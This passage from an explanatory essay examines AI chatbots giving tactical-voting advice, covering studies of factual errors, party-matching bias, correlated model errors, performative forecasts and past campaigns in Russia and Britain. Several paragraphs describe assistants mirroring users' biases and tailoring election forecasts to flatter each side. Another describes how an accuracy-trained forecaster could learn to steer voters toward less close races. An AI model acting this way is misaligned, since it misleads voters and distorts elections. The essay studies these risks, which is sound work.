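| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | A verifiable factual error | 6.9% (Google AI), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | A wrong or outdated answer in English | 12% |
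| Gardner | October 2026 | A wrong or outdated fact about how to vote | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan | October 2026 | The wrong district, where the guide named one | 22% |

These figures don't form a trend, because the questions, products and standards all differ. De la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, so their rate is probably higher than the national average. They also asked each question only once. Even the two rounds by States United covered different sets of states, six in the first and three in the second.

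A rate of zero doesn't mean the answers were good enough for tactical voting. In that same round, 88.9% of ChatGPT's answers about who was running for governor omitted at least one declared candidate. States United treats this as incompleteness, not inaccuracy, which is fair for a voter who wants a general idea of the field. But a tactical voter needs the whole list, because an omitted candidate may be the one splitting the vote.

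The research firm Forum AI found an even higher figure when it tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in spring 2026. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Longer answers have more chances to contain an error, and an error about a candidate's career would not necessarily make tactical advice wrong.

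### Getting the voter right

The values of u have to come from the voter. If she tells the assistant her order of preference and roughly how strong her preferences are, it only has to use them. But if she describes her opinions and asks it to work out which party she prefers, it may misjudge her preferences before it even considers tactics.

Liberties measured this in a Hungarian test. Simon explains that the researchers built five party profiles from questions in Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application. They gave each profile to ChatGPT and Gemini, asking first which party to vote for and then for a percentage match with each party. They repeated each combination of profile, chatbot and question ten times, for 200 answers in total. Both the percentages and the list of parties changed from run to run.

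The assistants did particularly badly with Tisza, the party that went on to defeat the governing Fidesz and win a two-thirds majority. If a voter wanted to remove Fidesz, an assistant that directed her to a small party instead of Tisza, the main challenger, would have misread her opinions and also wasted her vote.

The Dutch data protection authority found something similar when it compared chatbots with StemWijzer and a second voting advice application, Kieskompas. According to AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025), the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot. The Christian Democrats and three other parties almost never appeared, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. The centrist party D66, which came first in the election later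 that month, also barely appeared.

The Dutch pattern looks like a preference for the two ends of the political spectrum, and Erikson describes it as ignoring the middle ground. Chatbots might have overlooked Tisza, a minor party until 2024, because it rose after their training data was collected, but that is a less likely explanation for D66, which is 60 years old. In the authority's municipal test of 2026, chatbots leaned towards national parties.

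Matching a voter to a party is much easier when there are only two parties. In the AI Voting Advice Project's American test, models that gave a recommendation always named the party that fitted the voter. Tactical questions arise only when there are at least three serious options, and the European tests found most of the mistakes in those cases.

An assistant's errors in matching a voter to candidates also affect its tactical advice. Robert Siebelink, the Californian Democrat, asked Claude for tactics only after it had helped him narrow the field. If Claude had dropped a candidate he would have liked, even perfect tactical advice would have left that candidate out.

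### When the answer follows the question

David Rand, the Cornell professor who used AI in his own school board election, told The New York Times that AI tends to repeat users' biases back to them and to describe candidates from the voter's point of view. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), for which an MIT team questioned a dozen models throughout the campaign, also lists giving in to users' preferences as a known weakness of models, alongside invented facts and bad citations. Adam Berinsky, a leader of MIT's current project, says in Hsu that voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

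An assistant should give Taylor and a supporter of Pratt the same forecast but different tactical advice, because they value the candidates differently. What a voter says about her politics should change u in the formula, but not p. If an assistant tells Raman's supporters that she is surging and tells Bass's supporters that Raman has no chance, it is flattering both groups, and at least one of them will vote badly as a result.

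A researcher could easily test whether an assistant's forecasts depend on which candidate the user supports. The researcher would ask for each candidate's chance of finishing in the top two, first with no information about the user and then as a supporter of each candidate in turn. The answers should differ no more than they do when the same person asks twice.

The existing evidence covers factual questions and is fairly reassuring. De la Fuente and colleagues also wrote five leading questions for each state, based on false or misleading claims about topics such as non-citizen voting and tampering with voting machines. No model accepted these claims more than 4% of the time, although Muse Spark gave ambiguous answers to 22% of the questions and Gemini to 18%. Each conversation lasted only one turn, and a persistent user might get a model to accept such claims more often.

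Claims about voting machines have been checked many times, and an assistant can find the official answer. It is harder for an assistant to resist a user who is sure that their favourite candidate can win, because there is no official answer before the votes are counted. A user's question can also assume a tactic. Someone who asks "How can I help Bass stop Pratt?" has already settled on Bass, and an obliging assistant may never mention that a vote for Raman would do more to stop Pratt.

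### Finding the best ballot

Even with the right candidates, the right preferences and a good forecast, the assistant still has to work out which ballot is best. The benchmark that Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues published in June 2026 tests this step alone by giving the model everyone else's votes.

Each of the 600 elections has five voters and three to five candidates. The model fills in one voter's ballot, given that voter's true ranking, the other four ballots, the counting rule and the tie-break. The program that checks the answer has at most 120 possible ballots to try. In exactly half of the elections, an insincere ballot would elect a candidate the voter prefers to the one a sincere ballot would elect, and in the rest no ballot does better than the sincere one.

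Each model gets the same election with four different instructions. One tells it to vote by its true preferences, one tells it to get the best winner it can, one reminds it that honest voting matters, and one tells it to act as an expert in voting theory. With four models, the full experiment would produce 9,600 ballots.

The June paper has no model scores, but it reports how three simple strategies would do. Always voting sincerely avoids needless strategic votes but misses every helpful one. A program with access to every ballot finds all the helpful strategic votes. Picking a valid ballot at random produces a better winner in 22% of the elections where one is possible. Under ranked-choice voting, random ballots succeed 30% of the time, so a model that scored 35% there would have shown very little skill.

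The half of the elections where strategy can't help may matter more for advice, because voters in real elections rarely have a chance to gain from strategy. Random ballots are insincere in 93% of that half. A language model should do far better, but even a modest rate of needless tactics would be a problem in real elections.

Graham-Squire and McCune found that a compromise would have given some voters a better result in 3.8% of American ranked-choice elections without a first-round majority. In 1,000 such elections, an assistant that spotted every one of those chances but also suggested a compromise in 10% of the other elections would give good tactical advice 38 times and needless advice 96 times. About seven in ten of its suggestions to abandon a favourite would be mistaken. Many of those mistakes would be harmless, as a compromise by Palin's supporters in November 2022 would have been,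 but some voters would help to defeat a favourite who could have won.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues acknowledge that a good score on the benchmark would not show that a model can advise real voters. The four ballots are known, so the model has nothing to forecast. They suggest that a later version could replace the known ballots with a range of possible ones and score each choice by its expected value, which would bring the test much closer to the calculation a real voter faces. The benchmark also does not score the model's explanation. That makes sense for a model that votes, but someone who asks for advice needs to know what the advice depends on.

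### What better models and live search can fix

Many of the errors in these tests look fixable. De la Fuente and colleagues tested the models that were free to use in June 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since. The arithmetic errors should be the easiest to fix, since a model that can run a short program could repeat the Los Angeles calculation for several sizes of polling error in a second or two.

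In the New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, said that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over an AI tool, but that the tools were becoming more accurate. He would prefer them to draw on a curated, verified database of candidates and policies instead of the whole internet.

Live search helps with facts that have changed since a model's training. Anthropic asked two of its models more than 600 versions of questions about the midterms, including some about polling and key races. Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 95%. These rates measure how often the models looked for current information, but not whether they found it or used it correctly. Sonnet 4.6 had web search on in the June test by de la Fuente and colleagues, yet 36% of its English answers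 were wrong, outdated or incomplete.

Search can also introduce errors. The Post traced some of the wrong districts to voter-guide websites largely written by AI. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district after citing a site whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop". He later corrected the mistake.

Forecasts are more exposed to this than districts are, because campaigns want to influence forecasts. Velez notes that the current tools probably favour candidates who get more coverage in the local press and on social media. Campaigns have begun to publish more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points. Any candidate would want an assistant to repeat that the race is down to two people. An assistant that found Pratt's remark about wasted votes should have treated it as campaigning and looked for a poll.

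The companies' partnerships don't fill this gap. Tech Policy Press reports that OpenAI gets registration and voting information from Democracy Works and election results from the Associated Press, and that Anthropic also uses Democracy Works. Voters can use these sources to find out where to vote and who won the last election, but the sources don't include estimates of who will finish second in the next one.

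In races for governor or big-city mayor, an assistant can often find polls and allow for their errors. But most American ballots also include contests for judges, school boards and water districts that nobody has polled. An assistant may be able to guess who is ahead from past results and endorsements, but not precisely enough for a choice as close as the one between Bass and Raman. Without polls, even a more capable model would have no reliable numbers to put into the formula, and it should tell the voter so before suggesting that she give up her favourite.

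## What happens when many voters follow the same advice

One voter who follows bad tactical advice almost never changes a result, but thousands who follow the same advice from the same model might. Even a sound tactic can fail, or elect the candidate that the voters who use it like least, if too many or too few people try it.

### Too many followers or too few

In the Borda count election with four voters, either of two like-minded voters alone could have elected their favourite by burying the main rival. If both had done it, their last choice would have won. Slinko and White call this overshooting, which happens when too many like-minded voters cast the same strategic vote and end up worse off than if they had all voted sincerely. In undershooting, they end up worse off because too few of them cast it. A safe strategic vote, such as the compromise open to Palin's supporters in Alaska, carries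 neither risk as long as everyone else votes sincerely.

The two mathematicians got the idea from watching voters in New Zealand's 2005 general election. In one of their examples, 94 voters use the Borda count, and sincere votes would give B 99 points, A 96 and C 87. Seventeen voters sincerely rank the candidates A, B, C. Each of them who submits A, C, B instead moves one point from B to C. If between four and eight do this, A wins. If ten or more do it, the winner is C, the last choice of all 17.

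Undershooting is harder to produce. In their example, 41 voters rank five candidates, and C has 110 points, E 109 and B 102. Some voters whose true ranking is A, B, C, D, E submit B, A, D, C, E instead, hoping that B will replace C as the winner. Each of these ballots takes a point from C and gives one to B, so C falls behind E before B catches up. If two to six voters do this, E wins, even though they all rank E last. If eight or more do it, B wins.

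Many strategic votes are safe no matter how many people cast them. In Florida in 2000, George W. Bush finished 537 votes ahead of Al Gore, and 97,488 people voted for Ralph Nader. Any number of Nader supporters who preferred Gore to Bush could have switched to Gore without making a Bush win more likely. Too few switched to change the result, but those who did switch did not help Bush.

Under every rule covered by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a voter sometimes has a safe strategic vote, even when acting alone. But some elections that voters can manipulate have no safe strategic vote. Slinko and White describe a 33-voter election where the only people with a reason to vote strategically cannot do so safely.

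### A push-over vote that overshoots

Overshooting can happen under ranked-choice voting too. Suppose 100 voters hold these preferences:

- 44 rank A first, then B, then C
- 20 rank B first, then A, then C
- 9 rank B first, then C, then A
- 27 rank C first, then B, then A

If everyone votes sincerely, C comes last, all 27 of C's ballots pass to B, and B beats A by 56 to 44. A's supporters would rather A faced C in the final count, because B's supporters prefer A to C by 20 to 9. Some of them therefore try a push-over vote, ranking C first, A second and B third.

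| A's supporters who switch | First to drop out | Final count | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | C | B 56, A 44 | B |
| 3 to 13 | B | From A 61, C 39 to A 51, C 49 | A |
| 16 to 22 | A | From B 57, C 43 to B 51, C 49 | B |
| 24 or more | Nobody | C has a first-count majority | C |

The tactic works if between 7% and 30% of A's supporters use it. If slightly more do, they achieve nothing, and if more than half do, they elect their last choice. With 2, 14, 15 or 23 switchers, the result depends on how a tie is broken.

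An assistant can't tell from a single conversation with one of these voters which row of the table applies. Competition between assistants makes this harder. Suppose one company works out that about eight voters should switch and designs its advice to produce that number. If a rival does the same without knowing about the first, 16 people switch and B wins. If a third company does too, 24 switch and C wins.

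Advice to the other side also matters. If eight of A's supporters switch and four of C's supporters respond by ranking B first, the first count is A 36, B 33 and C 31. C is eliminated and B beats A by 56 to 44, the same result as with sincere ballots. An assistant that helps all sides equally could give both pieces of advice, so it can't assume that everyone else will vote sincerely.

### Pierce County, 2008

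In the 2008 race for county executive in Pierce County, Washington, compromise voting would have worked only if the right number of voters had done it. With three candidates left, Bunney had 118,690 votes, McCarthy 92,208 and Goings 77,417. Goings was eliminated, and McCarthy beat Bunney by 136,346 to 132,292. That was the worst result for 27,661 voters who had ranked Bunney first, Goings second and McCarthy third.

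Graham-Squire and McCune show that these voters could have elected Goings. At least 14,792 of them had to put Goings first for Goings to pass McCarthy. (The columns of their table give Goings ten more votes, which would lower this minimum to 14,782.) But no more than 26,481 could do this, because Bunney also had to stay ahead of McCarthy.

| Switch from Bunney to Goings | Bunney | Goings | McCarthy | Final count |
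|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118,690 | 77,417 | 92,208 | McCarthy 136,346, Bunney 132,292 |
| 20,000 | 98,690 | 97,417 | 92,208 | Goings 156,919, Bunney 111,020 |
| All 27,661 | 91,029 | 105,078 | 92,208 | McCarthy 119,583, Goings 105,078 |

If all 27,661 had switched, Bunney would have dropped out first. Another 27,375 Bunney supporters had ranked McCarthy second, and their ballots would have given McCarthy the win.

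Graham-Squire and McCune call the range relatively narrow and doubt that voters would make such calculations. The range runs from 53% to 96% of the group. Voters deciding separately would have had great trouble reaching the lower limit. If they had all followed one assistant's advice, they would have reached it easily but exceeded the upper limit.

By Slinko and White's definition, this was a safe strategic vote, because McCarthy was these voters' last choice, so no number of switchers could have produced a worse result. But its safety depended on a forecast that Bunney would lose the final count, and Bunney lost by only 4,054 votes. If 2,028 of McCarthy's final-round votes had gone to Bunney, Bunney would have won on sincere ballots, and advice to rank Goings first could have made these voters' favourite lose.

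### How large a group needs to be

Mathematicians have a general result on how many voters it takes to change an election's outcome, but it relies on the strong assumption that voters choose their ballots independently of one another. As the number of voters, n, grows, a group whose size grows more slowly than √n almost never has the power to change the outcome, while a group whose size grows faster almost always does. In an electorate of one million, √n is 1,000. An assistant that directed 1% of those voters would direct 10,000, ten times as many.

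If a million people each toss a fair coin to choose between two candidates, their choices mostly cancel out, and the winner typically leads by around 1,000 votes, the square root of the number of voters. If 10,000 voters all switch from one candidate to the other, the gap changes by 20,000 votes.

Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) prove in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* that for groups close to √n in size, where n is the number of voters, the chance of success rises smoothly as the group grows. Walsh had seen the same pattern in computer experiments with ranked-choice voting, where a group of about √n voters could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time.

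Mossel and colleagues assume that every voter's ranking is drawn from the same distribution and that every candidate keeps a real chance of winning however large the electorate becomes. Real elections seldom fit these assumptions. A candidate who leads by 52% to 48% among a million voters is 40,000 votes ahead, and 10,000 people switching sides would only halve that lead. *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022) describes an earlier result showing that, even when votes are independent, the number of voters needed to change the outcome may be zero, about the square root of the number of voters, or a fixed share of the electorate, or no number may be enough.

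The ballot records suggest that √n underestimates how many voters a compromise needs in real elections. The compromise in Pierce County needed 14,792 voters, which was about 5% of those still counted at that stage and 28 times √n. The one in Burlington in 2009 needed 372 of 8,833 voters, about 4%, and even the safe compromise in Alaska in August 2022 needed 1.4%. An assistant that directed 1% of the electorate would have directed too few voters in all three elections, even if all of them had held the right preferences.

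Slinko and White also object that theories about such groups rarely explain how the members find one another, agree on a plan and carry it out. They say the theories make more sense when an outside actor, such as a briber, directs the voters. A popular assistant could have a similar effect without paying anyone, even if its makers didn't intend it.

### How many votes an assistant could move now

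We can roughly estimate the advice's effect on the overall vote by multiplying the share of voters who ask for it (usage), the share of those who follow it (compliance), and how far it shifts their votes.

For usage, Pew's October 2026 survey suggests that about 3.2% of American adults wanted a chatbot's suggestions on how to decide.

We can mostly only guess how many voters would follow an AI assistant's advice. Nature's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes experiments by David Rand and colleagues in which chatbots argued for a candidate and changed people's voting intentions, with stronger effects on those who had opposed the candidate. But those chatbots were told to persuade, and the participants knew it. People who ask for advice may be more willing to take it, or they may use it only to confirm what they already think. We assume here that half of them follow it.

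In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election, along with how much each issue mattered to them. The issues were taxes and spending, immigration, and climate change. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the voters, while a standard matching formula using experts' ratings of the parties recommended it to 19% or 20%. The difference, about ten percentage points, gives a figure for the vote shift.

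The estimate is then 0.032 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.0016, or 1,600 votes per million. Other assumptions give other answers:

| Voters who ask | Share who follow the advice | Vote shift | Votes moved per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 25% | 10 points | 800 |
| 3.2% | 50% | 10 points | 1,600 |
| 10% | 50% | 10 points | 5,000 |
| 30% | 50% | 10 points | 15,000 |

The calculation combines American usage with a German result and assumes that everyone who asks uses Gemini or a model with the same lean. It also assumes that without the assistant, people would have voted as the formula recommends. Only 15% of the sample had actually voted for the AfD, so measured against their real votes, the shift is 14 points and the second row becomes 2,240. But voters who dislike the AfD would probably ignore advice more often when it favors that party.

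Moving 1,600 votes per million would matter only in a very close race, though it would change the gap between two leading parties by 3,200 if all the votes moved from one to the other. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula had matched with the conservative CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Gemini recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to only 2% of respondents, while the formula recommended it to 5%. In a country with a 5% threshold, a party near that line could lose all its list seats after a much smaller shift.

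Some of the changed votes would match the voters' views better. For just over half of respondents, the party Gemini chose was closer to their views on the three issues than the party they had actually supported, and for about 12% it was further away. The match improved most for people with little interest in politics.

For tactical advice, the vote shift is close to 100% within a group of voters with the same preferences if an assistant gives them all the same answer, so only usage and compliance matter. At 3.2% usage and 50% compliance, about 440 of Pierce County's 27,661 voters would have switched, but nearly 15,000 needed to. At present, shared tactical advice is therefore much more likely to reach too few people than too many. This could change quickly, because about half of American adults already use chatbots for something. In the push-over example, if half of A's supporters asked and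 half of those complied, 11 would switch and A would win. If everyone who asked complied, 22 would switch and B would win.

### Different assistants, similar mistakes

If voters use several competing assistants, one company's mistake should do less damage. This works only if the assistants make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Progress in AI may therefore make this problem worse.

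Tactical advice depends on forecasts, and Spiro (2026) tested AI forecasts more directly in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. All three models tended to overestimate the chance of a yes answer.

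Part of that correlation arises because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome. Any two cautious forecasters will miss in the same direction when something unlikely happens, even if they reasoned independently. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which suggests that this effect doesn't explain all of the correlation among the models, but those figures come from other studies.

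A standard formula shows how little extra information correlated forecasters provide. If N forecasters have errors with correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho), they are worth about

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With Spiro's 0.77, three assistants are worth about 1.2. Copies of one model can be nearly as alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies had an average error correlation of 0.68 and so were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Trading with one another in a simulated market, ten copies were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone. A voter who checks one assistant's forecast against another's will often find that they agree, and should not take much comfort from it.

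When models share an error, the people who use them don't necessarily adopt it. Spiro also looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, and found no detectable movement towards the models' forecasts beyond what the outcomes explained. However, the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users are also much better forecasters than the models were, so they had little reason to copy them. Voters in an unpolled school board race have less information, so they may be more likely to follow a model.

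Disagreement between assistants also has a drawback. If one tells Pratt's opponents in Los Angeles to back Bass and another tells them to back Raman, neither candidate gets the full benefit of their strategic votes. Mixed advice helps prevent too many voters from switching to the same candidate, but it can also defeat a compromise candidate who needs many voters to switch.

### When shared advice helps

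New York's 1970 US Senate race shows what can happen when voters don't coordinate. James Buckley, a Conservative, won with 39% of the vote against two candidates who were more liberal, Richard Ottinger with 37% and Charles Goodell with 24%. Ottinger would have won if about 8% of Goodell's voters had switched to him.

Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, describe how expectations produce results like this. Voters act on their preferences and on their beliefs about which candidates are in contention. If the votes they cast then justify those beliefs, the result is a voting equilibrium. At least one always exists, and there may be several. In the earlier electorate of one hundred, with L, M and R competing under plurality, there are three when everyone votes for the candidate they prefer of the expected top two:

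| Expected top two | Votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| L and R | L 53, R 47 | L |
| L and M | M 60, L 40 | M |
| M and R | M 65, R 35 | M |

Each expectation comes true because people act on it. A poll of first choices would show L on 40%, R on 35% and M on 25%, so an assistant that considered only the top two would tell M's supporters to choose between L and R. L would then win, although 60% of voters prefer M to L. If the assistant instead told R's supporters that M would beat L with their help, the shared advice could let them elect M, which they could not do by acting separately.

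In *On the theory of strategic voting*, Myatt explains why voters often fail to coordinate on their own. In his model, opponents of an unpopular incumbent need to unite behind one of two challengers, but each voter judges the challengers' support from private information, such as conversations or an imperfect reading of the polls. The stable result is partial coordination, with only some of them voting strategically. An assistant that gives everyone the same forecast could make coordination more complete, but if the forecast is wrong, the whole group will make the same mistake.

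If many voters followed an assistant's advice, its makers would also gain power over the result. According to *One Person Many Votes* (2008), an election in which a divided majority faces a united minority has several equilibria. This leaves it open to "focal manipulations", in which someone influences the result by drawing attention to one candidate. An assistant that says the race is between candidates L and R helps make that true, so its forecast looks accurate afterwards.

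### Advice that allows for its own effect

One remedy is to include the effect of the advice in the forecast. In 1954 Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, showed that a public election forecast can come true even if voters react to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the argument. Let x be a candidate's published forecast share of the vote, and let R(x) be the share the candidate gets after voters have seen it. The forecast comes true if

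R(x) = x

Shares can't go below 0 or above 1, so R(0) is at least 0 and R(1) is at most 1. If R is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the result, then R(x) − x must equal zero for some x from 0 to 1. That x is called a fixed point.

Suppose a candidate forecast to get a share x of the vote actually gets R(x) = 0.10 + 0.6x, because supporters desert the candidate as the forecast falls. A forecast of 30% produces a result of 28%. A new forecast of 28% produces 26.8%, and with repeated updates the forecast and result converge at 25%. To start at 25%, an assistant would need to know how voters react to the forecast, and nobody has measured that for AI advice.

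Tactical advice can also break the continuity condition, because it often changes suddenly at a threshold. Say a small party has 4.5% support and needs 5%, and supporters of a larger allied party ask an assistant whether to lend the small party their votes. If the forecast is below 5%, the assistant says yes, and the lent votes add one percentage point, bringing the party to 5.5%. If the forecast is 5% or more, the assistant says no, and the party gets 4.5%, so no forecast can come true. The assistant could fix this by advising fewer people to lend their votes as the forecast rises, from all of them at 5% to none at 6%. A forecast of 5.25% would then lead three quarters of them to lend their votes, and the party would get exactly 5.25%.

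Simon's argument guarantees that a fixed point exists, but there may be several, as with L, M and R, and the choice between them can decide the winner. A forecast can also be consistent with the reactions it causes and still be poor. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) drops Simon's continuity condition and shows that a forecaster can pass a demanding test of this consistency while having the largest possible expected error.

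Rewarding accuracy creates another problem because, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, a forecaster whose predictions affect events can improve either by learning what people will do or by steering them towards something easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that a forecaster scored on accuracy may do best with a prediction that isn't a fixed point, even when only one fixed point exists. Since one-sided races are easier to predict than close ones, a company that trained an assistant to forecast elections accurately, and let those forecasts influence voters, could unintentionally reward it for making races less close.

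*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) advises against building voters' reactions into election forecasts, even though doing so might make them more accurate, because forecasts should stay simple enough to audit and free of any attempt to manipulate voters. The objection is strong, particularly since the lack of a clear method is already one of the main complaints about AI voting advice. A more modest option is to give the forecast as if nobody acted on the advice, and state separately how many voters would have to switch for the tactic to work. A Bunney supporter in Pierce County could then have heard that the compromise needed about 15,000 people, and judged for herself whether that many were likely to switch.

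### Telling only some voters to switch

Another way to prevent overshooting is to advise only some of the people who ask. If the push-over example is scaled up by 1,000, A has 44,000 supporters. Suppose an assistant tells a random 30% of those who ask to rank C first. If all 44,000 ask and comply, about 13,200 switch, and A wins. If fewer than about 15% of them ask and comply, too few switch to change the result. Choosing people at random therefore prevents this otherwise unsafe tactic from backfiring in this electorate.

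The lottery needs a very accurate forecast, though. Suppose B's supporters actually prefer A to C by 17,000 to 12,000, not by the forecast 20,000 to 9,000. The forecast is then wrong about the second choices of three voters in a hundred, and polls rarely report second choices. If everyone asked for advice and followed it, C would win with 52.2%.

Making a model's answers more random is not an adequate substitute. Kim and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, in some competitive settings, adding noise or using a different model from everyone else can be better than using the most accurate one. But they also cite research on computer code in which more random settings did not make a model's output much more diverse. Randomly varying the answer about whom to support would also give some voters worse advice, without getting the right number of them to switch.

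A deliberate lottery also gives different instructions to people with identical preferences. Liberties criticised ChatGPT and Gemini for inconsistent answers, and an outsider testing such an assistant would see the same inconsistency. The company could tell users about the lottery and why it exists. But a user who knows about it can ask again until she gets the answer she prefers, or leave the unpleasant vote to someone else.

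### Advising only safe votes

The simplest remedy is to recommend a strategic vote only if it is safe. This is easy to test with three candidates. If the voter's last choice would win on sincere ballots, no number of like-minded voters can make things worse by switching. If the second choice would win, voters who switch to help their favourite may elect their last choice instead, as happened with the push-over vote. The assistant can check for this by recounting the election for every possible number of switchers, from one to the whole group. For larger fields, Slinko and White cite fast methods for finding safe votes under some rules.

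This would allow the compromises in Pierce County and Alaska and rule out the push-over vote. It would also rule out some tactics that would have worked, such as a push-over vote by a group too small to overshoot. That seems acceptable, because push-over votes are seldom useful and hard to get right.

The other two weaknesses are more serious. The test requires a correct forecast of the sincere result, which in Pierce County depended on a margin of 1.5 percentage points. It also assumes that voters with other preferences vote sincerely, although many of them may be asking the same assistant. A more careful version would repeat the recount, allowing for polling errors and for some of the other groups following their own advice. The assistant would then recommend the tactic only if it rarely did harm.

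In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to consider how many people a harm affects, because "wide-scale societal harms are generally worse than local or more contained ones". They also want it to protect the structures that support collective decision-making and self-government, and to avoid encouraging unhealthy dependence on AI. They ask Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power needs. The point about scale also applies to tactical voting, although tactical voting is lawful and none of these passages is about it.

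A tactical suggestion in one conversation affects a single ballot, but the company that trains the model in effect decides what every voter with the same question will hear. It should therefore test the advice as a policy for all of them. The company is also best placed to know how many people ask. If AI companies published how many users had sought tactical advice in each race, even in broad ranges, voters could judge whether a compromise candidate was likely to attract enough support, and researchers could replace the usage figure in the estimate with actual data.

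## What past tactical-voting campaigns did to election results

Nobody has measured how tactical advice from AI assistants affects election results. The closest evidence comes from organised campaigns in Russia, Britain, Hong Kong and Taiwan that told many people whom to vote for. These campaigns ran under different counting rules, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### One name per district in Russia

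In September 2019 the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny introduced Smart Voting. His team picked the strongest challenger to the authorities' candidate in each district, and voters could look up the name online. Turchenko explains in *The impact of smart voting on the 2020 elections* that the project was meant for plurality elections with one or several seats per district.

Candidates on Navalny's list won 20 of the 45 seats in Moscow's city assembly that month, which University of Helsinki (2020) calls the opposition's best victory since the early 2000s. It is harder to say how many would have won without the list, because his team chose strong candidates. *Assessing the Effectiveness of "Smart Voting" Strategy* calls the optimistic conclusions about Moscow "unsubstantiated and premature".

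St Petersburg's municipal elections, held on the same day, were a better test. They had many candidates, so researchers could compare results with and without Navalny's support, as Riddle's *How smart is smart voting* explains. According to the University of Turku's *Strategic voting and the regime's response in Russia*, being on Navalny's list raised a candidate's result by about 7% of the popular vote.

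Turchenko and Golosov (2023), in *Coordinated Voting Against the Autocracy*, found that the list also helped opposition candidates across the country in the 2020 regional and local elections. The effect was largest in regional capitals and other big cities, and smaller where more people voted early. Turchenko thinks the list probably worked by bringing out opposition voters who had previously stayed at home. If so, some of the gain came from higher turnout rather than from voters abandoning their favourite candidate. All these estimates measure candidates' results, so they don't show what share of voters followed the list.

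In response, the state censor, Roskomnadzor, blocked the Smart Voting website eleven days before voting began in the national parliamentary election of 17 to 19 September 2021. On the first day of voting, Apple and Google removed Navalny's app, which carried the recommendations, from their Russian app stores. Russian officials had reportedly threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff. Zavadskaya concludes in *Resistance at the polls* that repression and tighter control of elections eventually made the strategy impossible.

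The removal is relevant to AI assistants because they also reach voters through a few large companies. If a government pressed an AI company to stop giving tactical advice, or to give it to only one side, voters might not notice, whereas they can see when an app disappears from a store.

### Rival websites in Britain

Britain's opposition voters have had the opposite problem of too many advisers. In the December 2019 general election, opponents of Brexit wanted to unite behind whichever candidate could beat the Conservative in each constituency. Under plurality voting, they had to choose between Labour, the Liberal Democrats and, in some places, the Greens or a nationalist party.

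Hanretty's *Tactical voting advice sites* describes four websites that offered tactical-voting advice. Two of them, getvoting.org and remainunited.org, used multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP). In MRP, analysts use a large national poll to estimate how support for each party varies with voters' age, education and past vote, and with the character of the constituency. They then apply those estimates to the mix of people in each constituency, which lets them make a forecast even where the poll reached only a handful of people. A third site, tactical.vote, relied on the 2017 results, and the fourth, peoples-vote.uk, made its own judgements after talking to candidates and pollsters.

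Best for Britain, the campaign group behind getvoting.org, claimed the site had 3.8 million unique visitors. In the British Election Study, 6% of respondents said they used tactical voting websites when considering how to vote.

Hanretty measured the effect of getvoting.org's endorsements by comparing constituencies where the site's model put the Liberal Democrats just ahead of the next anti-Brexit party with those where it put them just behind. The two groups should have been nearly alike, except that the site endorsed the Liberal Democrats in the first and usually a rival in the second. The endorsement raised the Liberal Democrat vote share by about four and a half percentage points, roughly twice the advantage of being the sitting MP.

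This is the best estimate of the effect of tactical advice in Britain, but it is surprisingly large. If only 6% of voters used any tactical-voting site, a shift of 4.5 points would mean three quarters of them let getvoting.org decide between the two parties. Some of those people would have voted for the same party anyway. The advice probably also reached people who never visited the site, through newspapers, leaflets and friends. The sites may also have had more users in close seats, or the estimate may be somewhat too high.

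Tactical-voting websites can have a large effect on the endorsed party without many more people voting tactically. *Tactical Voting and Electoral Pacts in the 2019 UK General Election* (Mellon, 2022) found that tactical voting was only slightly more common than at earlier elections, so the websites may mostly have changed which party tactical voters chose.

### Seats where the advice conflicted

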